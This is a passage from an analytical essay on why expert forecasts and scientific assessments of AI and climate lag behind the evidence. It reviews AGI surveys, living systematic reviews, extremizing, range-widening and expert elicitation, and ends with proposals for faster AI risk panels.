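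The evidence is much thinner for general AI. AI Impacts' date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row, by about 2, 12 and 5 years. But three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, and the date for occupations first moved later. On the other hand, each year that passes without HLMI tends to push the date back, much as each year without a failure lowered the engineer's estimate for the dam. If researchers had kept to the 45-year wait they forecast in 2016, the 2024 survey would have given 2069 instead of 2042. The revisions have been large enough to outweigh that drift, which suggests that the researchers have learned, but we can't tell from the revisions whether they have learned enough.

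Definitions make the dates even harder to compare. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if they do. The overall chance is therefore only 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

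Some researchers think AGI already exists under a less demanding definition. A Cybernews poll in October 2026 defined it as any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers who answered, 22% said AGI existed and another 24% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small to compare with LEAP's, but much of the gap between "now" and "2050" is probably due to different definitions of AGI rather than disagreement about the state of AI.

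LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that someone certain of slow progress could still answer 10% if she expected a tenth of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute then changed the wording, as noted in an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

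### Fast progress on tests and slow growth

The same experts who underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks also expect modest economic effects. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, and annual US economic growth of 2.5%. Underestimating benchmark performance does not necessarily mean that these experts are underestimating growth too.

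They need not be, because a better score changes the economy only through the work that AI can do. Suppose AI can help with a tenth of all work, and an economist expects it to make that tenth five times as fast. The present output would then take

0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92

of the present time, so output per hour would rise by 8.7%. If AI instead makes that tenth a hundred times as fast, the gain is 11%. The economist was wrong about AI's speed by a factor of 20 and about output by little more than two percentage points. Over ten years, the difference comes to about 0.2 points of growth a year, because the other nine-tenths of the work takes as long as before.

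Most jobs also differ from benchmarks in ways that slow adoption. Test questions are clear and have known answers, while an accountant has to find out what the client wants, get hold of missing papers and take responsibility if the figures are wrong. If AI succeeds nine times out of ten, somebody still has to find the one failure. According to Portfolio, the median expert on LEAP expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, but this would save less than 18% of working time because AI assistance saves only part of each hour.

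Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tried to measure AI's performance on more ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, and had experienced workers judge the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. This improvement was steady but much less dramatic than the growth in time horizons over the same period. If the trend continues, the best models will reach success rates of 88 to 97% on most such tasks by 2030, but only at a minimally sufficient standard and only on tasks that AI can attempt through text.

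Slow growth is therefore a defensible forecast for someone whose reasons concern adoption and the rest of the work, but less so for someone who expected AI to remain bad at mathematics and programming, since that reason no longer holds. LEAP's panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Researchers could therefore check which reason each expert gave before the benchmark results came in.

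The calculation also assumes that the share of work that AI can speed up stays fixed, and an expert who keeps misjudging benchmarks might be badly wrong about that share. If better AI could speed up half of all work instead of a tenth, making that half a hundred times as fast would nearly double output per hour. AI research might be part of that half, and faster research could increase the share again. Some experts think that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Because they disagree so strongly, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of this question.

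## Ways to shorten the lag and to report extremes

Researchers in medicine, forecasting and risk analysis have developed separate remedies for slow publication, revisions that are too small, and ranges that leave out the worst cases. Of these remedies, living reviews are the best documented in practice, and their results have been mixed.

### Reviews that stay open

Medical researchers proposed the living systematic review in 2014. After publication, the review team keeps searching the literature, often every month, and revises the review when an important study appears. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) explain the need for this in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* by noting that a study's results typically take 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach an ordinary review. *Living systematic reviews in rehabilitation science can improve evidence-based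 healthcare* puts the median time to an update at about three years for reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews, and five years for others.

Watching for new evidence can take little work. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot teams, which screened between 3 and 300 new records a month. Review authors' time ranged from five minutes to 32 hours a month. But only one review was formally republished during the pilot, so these figures are little evidence of how much work it takes to revise a text.

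The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on the disease. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated and only four had been updated more than once. The median time from search to publication was 152 days, not much shorter than the 190 days between the evidence cutoff and publication of the IPCC's last physical science report. Updates typically came out 410 days after the previous version. That is much faster than three years, but the figure leaves out the 13 reviews with no second version.

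De Silva and colleagues also compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials that an Australian team kept up to date. The reviews had not yet dealt with 119 of the 241 relevant trials. Missing trials do not prove that a review's conclusions were wrong, and most of the review authors interviewed thought their conclusions still held. But six of the 12 updated reviews reported changed conclusions in their latest version.

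Much of the delay came after the authors had finished. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions they submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 later ones that fast. Authors also lost funding and went back to their normal jobs. Software that speeds up the search can't fix either problem. Natarajan and colleagues report that one AI system cut the work of screening studies by 65 to 85% in simulations, but only one of the 34 tools in a survey of the field helped with publishing updates.

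Some teams kept up with new evidence. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times as it grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. An Australian taskforce, which built on methods and systems from earlier projects, could revise its treatment advice within days of a major study, according to *Care for adults with COVID‐19*. *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?* describes how a team can update one recommendation in a living guideline without reopening the whole document. An assessment panel could do the same with a single finding, such as a growth rate.

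### Letting the evidence set the date

Teams that write living guidelines agree in advance on what will trigger an update. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* lists several triggers, including a directly relevant study and the withdrawal of a drug from the market. The teams also search more often where research moves faster. At the height of the pandemic they searched daily for COVID-19 studies, while a team working on stroke searches every three months, according to *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*

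*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same approach for estimates of AI risk. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who generally agreed that changes in the evidence, not just a fixed calendar, should prompt updates. Possible triggers include the release of a much more capable model and a new kind of attack. The experts also wanted a register of each estimate's assumptions, so that analysts can see which ones a new result undermines. With such a register, the second International AI Safety Report could have flagged its seven-month doubling time as soon as METR published a faster one.

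A trigger also limits how wrong a published figure can become. Suppose a panel starts an update whenever the true value reaches twice the published one, and needs *L* months to publish. If the quantity doubles every *d* months, then

largest error factor = 2 × 2^(*L*/*d*)

If a quantity doubles every four months and each update takes two months to produce, a panel that publishes three updates a year will never understate the quantity by more than a factor of 2.8. With an annual report that takes as long to produce, the understatement could reach a factor of 11. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, one update a year would be enough to keep the error below 2.8.

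Short interim reports, such as the AI Safety Report's Key Updates and the UN panel's briefs, already work somewhat like this. They take less effort than a full edition because the writers reopen only a few findings, but readers have to figure out which other findings in the old edition are out of date. Interim reports also need a team with money and time between editions, which many Cochrane authors lacked.

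### Correcting an average that moves too little

Extremizing corrects for the under-reaction that comes from averaging forecasts with a shared starting belief. It moves an average probability *p* further from 50%. The usual formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

log[*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)] = *a* × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Here *p*\* is the corrected probability. If the average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. With *a* = 2, the corrected odds are (7/3)² = 5.44, a probability of 84%.

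The right value of *a* depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Suppose four experts all start at 50%, and each sees separate evidence that moves her to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 2.33. Someone with all four pieces would have odds of 2.33⁴ = 29.6, or 97%, so *a* should be 4. If all four experts have instead read the same study, 70% is already correct and *a* should be 1.

Extremizing made the averages of separate forecasters more accurate in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. It helped much less with teams of top forecasters, who had already shared what they knew. So it suits surveys better than negotiated assessments. Even in surveys of AI researchers, the right extremizing factor may be close to 1, because most respondents follow the same public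 test results.

The formula can make estimates much worse when the experts did not start at 50%. Say a dam has a 2% chance of failing, and two inspectors find separate signs of damage that each justify raising the figure to 10%. Each sign multiplies the odds by 5.4, so together they imply a 38% chance of failure. Extremizing the inspectors' average of 10% with *a* = 2 gives 1.2%, which is lower than the 2% estimate from before anyone found damage. For rare disasters, analysts therefore need to move the average away from the starting belief instead of from 50%.

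Extremizing also calls for caution when forecasters are overconfident, because it makes their average even more overconfident. Analysts usually choose *a* using past questions with known answers, but Eva and Winkler found that corrections of economic forecasts based on past errors often did poorly on later data. Having experts exchange their evidence, where they can, is safer than guessing how much of it overlaps.

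### Widening ranges from past errors

Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists' stated uncertainties had been too small for the errors that later came to light. In a short 1992 *Nature* article on sea level, Alexander Shlyakhter and Daniel Kammen proposed measuring how large past errors had been compared with the stated uncertainty, then widening new ranges accordingly. Very large errors had been far more common than a bell curve allows, so they used a curve whose tails shrink more slowly.

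Suppose a panel has published 12 projections, each with a likely range, and the outcomes are now known. Divide each error by half the width of its range, so that any result above 1 is a miss:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 4.2

Only five of the 12 outcomes fell inside their ranges, when about eight should have. Dividing each outcome's distance from the middle of its range by half the range's width gives 12 ratios. The eighth-smallest is 1.6, so ranges 1.6 times as wide would have held eight outcomes. If the panel now projects that the lake will rise by 50 centimetres, give or take 10, it should publish 50, give or take 16.

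The correction matters more in the tail. The errors average 1.5, and a simple curve with slowly shrinking tails, fitted to that average, gives

chance of an error larger than *x* = e^(−*x*/1.5)

An error of more than 30 centimetres is more than three times the original 10 centimetres, so its chance is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the lake has about a 7% chance of rising by more than 80 centimetres. If the original range is treated as part of a bell curve, that chance is 0.2%.

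Forecasters already use past errors in this way. The US National Hurricane Center has long sized the cone on its storm maps so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would have fallen inside it. The centre makes many forecasts every season and knows each outcome within days. A panel that projects sea level in 2100 has no such record, and must estimate its likely errors from those of shorter projections or projections in other subjects. Shlyakhter, Kammen and their colleagues did this with energy and population projections, but nobody can be sure that ice sheets will surprise scientists as often as economies do.

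Widening the range is also the wrong way to correct errors that all fall on one side. The IEA would have done better to raise its central estimate for solar than to widen its projections equally in both directions, which would have warned grid planners about a collapse in installations as well as a boom. And a panel that has already changed its methods may no longer need wider ranges to account for its old errors.

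### Asking experts about the worst cases

When researchers have neither a reliable model nor a useful record, they can still question specialists formally, through structured expert elicitation. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for a quantity, typically the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The experts also answer test questions from their own field to which the organisers already know the answers. If an expert's ranges are well calibrated and reasonably narrow, the organisers give her more weight. If most of the correct answers fall outside her ranges, she may get no weight.

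The organisers then combine the experts' whole distributions, so the result still reflects the fears of a well-informed minority. In the earlier example, five authors' estimates of the chance of very rapid ice loss averaged 9.6%. If the most worried author, who said 30%, did best on the test questions and got double weight, the weighted average would be 13%.

Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues used this method with 22 ice-sheet specialists and published the results in 2019. The table gives the combined estimate of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100.

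| Warming | Median (m) | 95th percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 5°C | 0.51 | 1.78 |

At 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile was three and a half times the median. With seawater expansion and glacier melt included, total sea-level rise at that percentile was above 2 metres. A report that gave only medians, or even likely ranges, would have left out these high values.

The test questions check how well experts judge their own uncertainty about known facts, so they cannot show who is right about 2100. The experts' projections may also have been influenced by DeConto and Pollard's ice-cliff estimate, which was then only three years old. The IPCC used the survey only in its low-confidence projections and the storyline based on them. That seems about right, because the survey records what informed people could not rule out.

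The method is harder to apply to AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates, and that the process is slow and expensive. They considered two substitutes, skilled general forecasters and AI models playing the part of experts. Using AI models is cheap, but it means asking AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI, and nobody can yet check their answers against real catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues also argue that analysts rely on expert opinion partly because existing tests of AI measure the wrong things, so better tests would reduce the need for it.

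### Publishing the disagreement

A panel can also publish its members' disagreements. This takes almost no extra work and is most useful when requiring agreement would remove extreme possibilities from the report. Bommasani, who favours a consensus process for AI, concedes that such a process can exclude or play down these possibilities, and that AI experts disagree about them most.

Dissenters sometimes find a report too alarming. In the interim edition of the AI Safety Report, Ireland's representative recorded a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative", as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Readers learned that the panel was not unanimous, but a government cannot use a complaint about tone to make plans. A dissent is more useful if it includes a probability, the reason for it and the evidence that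 would change the dissenter's mind, because other researchers can check it later.

The main danger of reporting dissenting views is that a lobby group could quote one dissenter as if half the panel agreed with her. Stating how many authors hold each view would make that harder.

### Proposals for assessing AI

Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 workshop of AI and international relations experts. They concluded that no single report could be fast, broad, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to most governments, so they proposed two. The United Nations would produce one on the benefits and risks of AI, over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments could help choose the second report's questions, but the scientists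 would control its text.

They also wanted the two reports to share advisers and events without depending on each other. The fast report would lose its speed if it had to wait for a UN negotiation. They compared three possible permanent hosts, the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, and found drawbacks in each. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite a related proposal from Oxford researchers that the institutes jointly produce annual or biannual reports.

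The world now has two reports, but they differ less than Pouget and colleagues recommended. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), the UN panel grew out of an advisory body that the secretary-general set up in 2023. The panel reports every year and adds briefs in between, which is good for speed. However, Bengio helps lead both bodies, so a mistaken judgement of his could affect both reports. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to contribute to both, but warned that too much entanglement would let problems in one report spread to the other.

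Bommasani thinks the existing reports gather evidence well but leave a gap, since nobody runs a process for getting AI scientists to agree. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to try three inexpensive pilots:

- a standing working group that meets throughout the year
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict
- public debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

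Bommasani would start with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to use. The surveys are the most promising of the pilots for tracking changes of opinion, because they would measure disagreement every year and show whether debate reduces it. He expects many researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business, and he replies that its scope has always grown. A stronger objection is that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry. He acknowledges this and would manage it with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers.

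Jackson and colleagues worry more about pressure from companies and governments. Their workshop participants liked the idea of a body that, like the IPCC, compares risk estimates from several independent teams. But they warned that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks as low, and that governments with similar interests have put pressure on the IPCC. They also say that the IPCC's reports have historically understated the pace of climate change, though its 1990 projections of warming and sea level show a more mixed record. AI companies do have the incentive they describe. A company may sometimes gain from making its products sound powerful, but it has little to gain from a high official estimate of the harm they could do.

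AI risk estimates may be too low not only because of pressure but also because analysts can model only some of the ways AI might cause a disaster. The total for those ways is therefore often a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues want methods for deciding whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. To label such a total, a panel would only need to add the phrase "lower bound", which would also have improved the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table.

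### What faster reports can get wrong

A panel that publishes more often has more chances to react to noise. Suppose the true value is constant and each month's studies measure it with a random error. If the panel adopts each month's result as its new estimate, two out of three revisions will reverse the direction of the one before. Averaging the last 12 months would cut the typical error by more than two-thirds, but the average would lag far behind a quantity that doubles every four months. The right compromise depends on whether the subject changes faster than its measurements fluctuate.

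Repeated analysis also produces false discoveries. A treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing a single run of the usual statistical test. If researchers repeat the test after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 19%. Natarajan and colleagues describe methods that correct for this. They say a review may not need the correction if it only displays the latest evidence, but may need it if a positive result triggers a decision.

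The choice of triggers can also bias a panel's estimates. If the panel reopens its estimate for every record score but not for every failed replication, its estimates will drift upwards even when the evidence doesn't. The triggers should therefore apply equally to surprises in both directions.

Some striking new results, like the 2018 ocean-heat study, will turn out to be wrong whatever rule a panel follows. A panel can limit the damage by issuing provisional notices separately from its assessment, as Bengio did with his note on o3. Governments can then take steps that are easy to reverse, such as ordering more tests. California instead told planners to use its high 2018 sea-level figure for critical structures, which can lead to construction that is hard to reverse, such as a taller sea wall.

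Legitimacy is harder to protect, because it comes partly from the slow steps. Governments that have spent a week arguing over a summary find it difficult to disown that summary. Pouget and colleagues describe the UN's committee on radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve, as a partial alternative. They doubt that this model would suit AI, since radiation science is relatively stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee.

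Governments could also approve the rules in advance, including the questions, the triggers for an update and the method of calculation, and leave the numbers to the scientists. A panel could then publish an update in weeks without a new negotiation. Living guidelines already use agreed triggers, but their users are mostly doctors who want the same thing from them. The arrangement might not survive the first update that displeased a powerful government, which could still withdraw its support for the rules.
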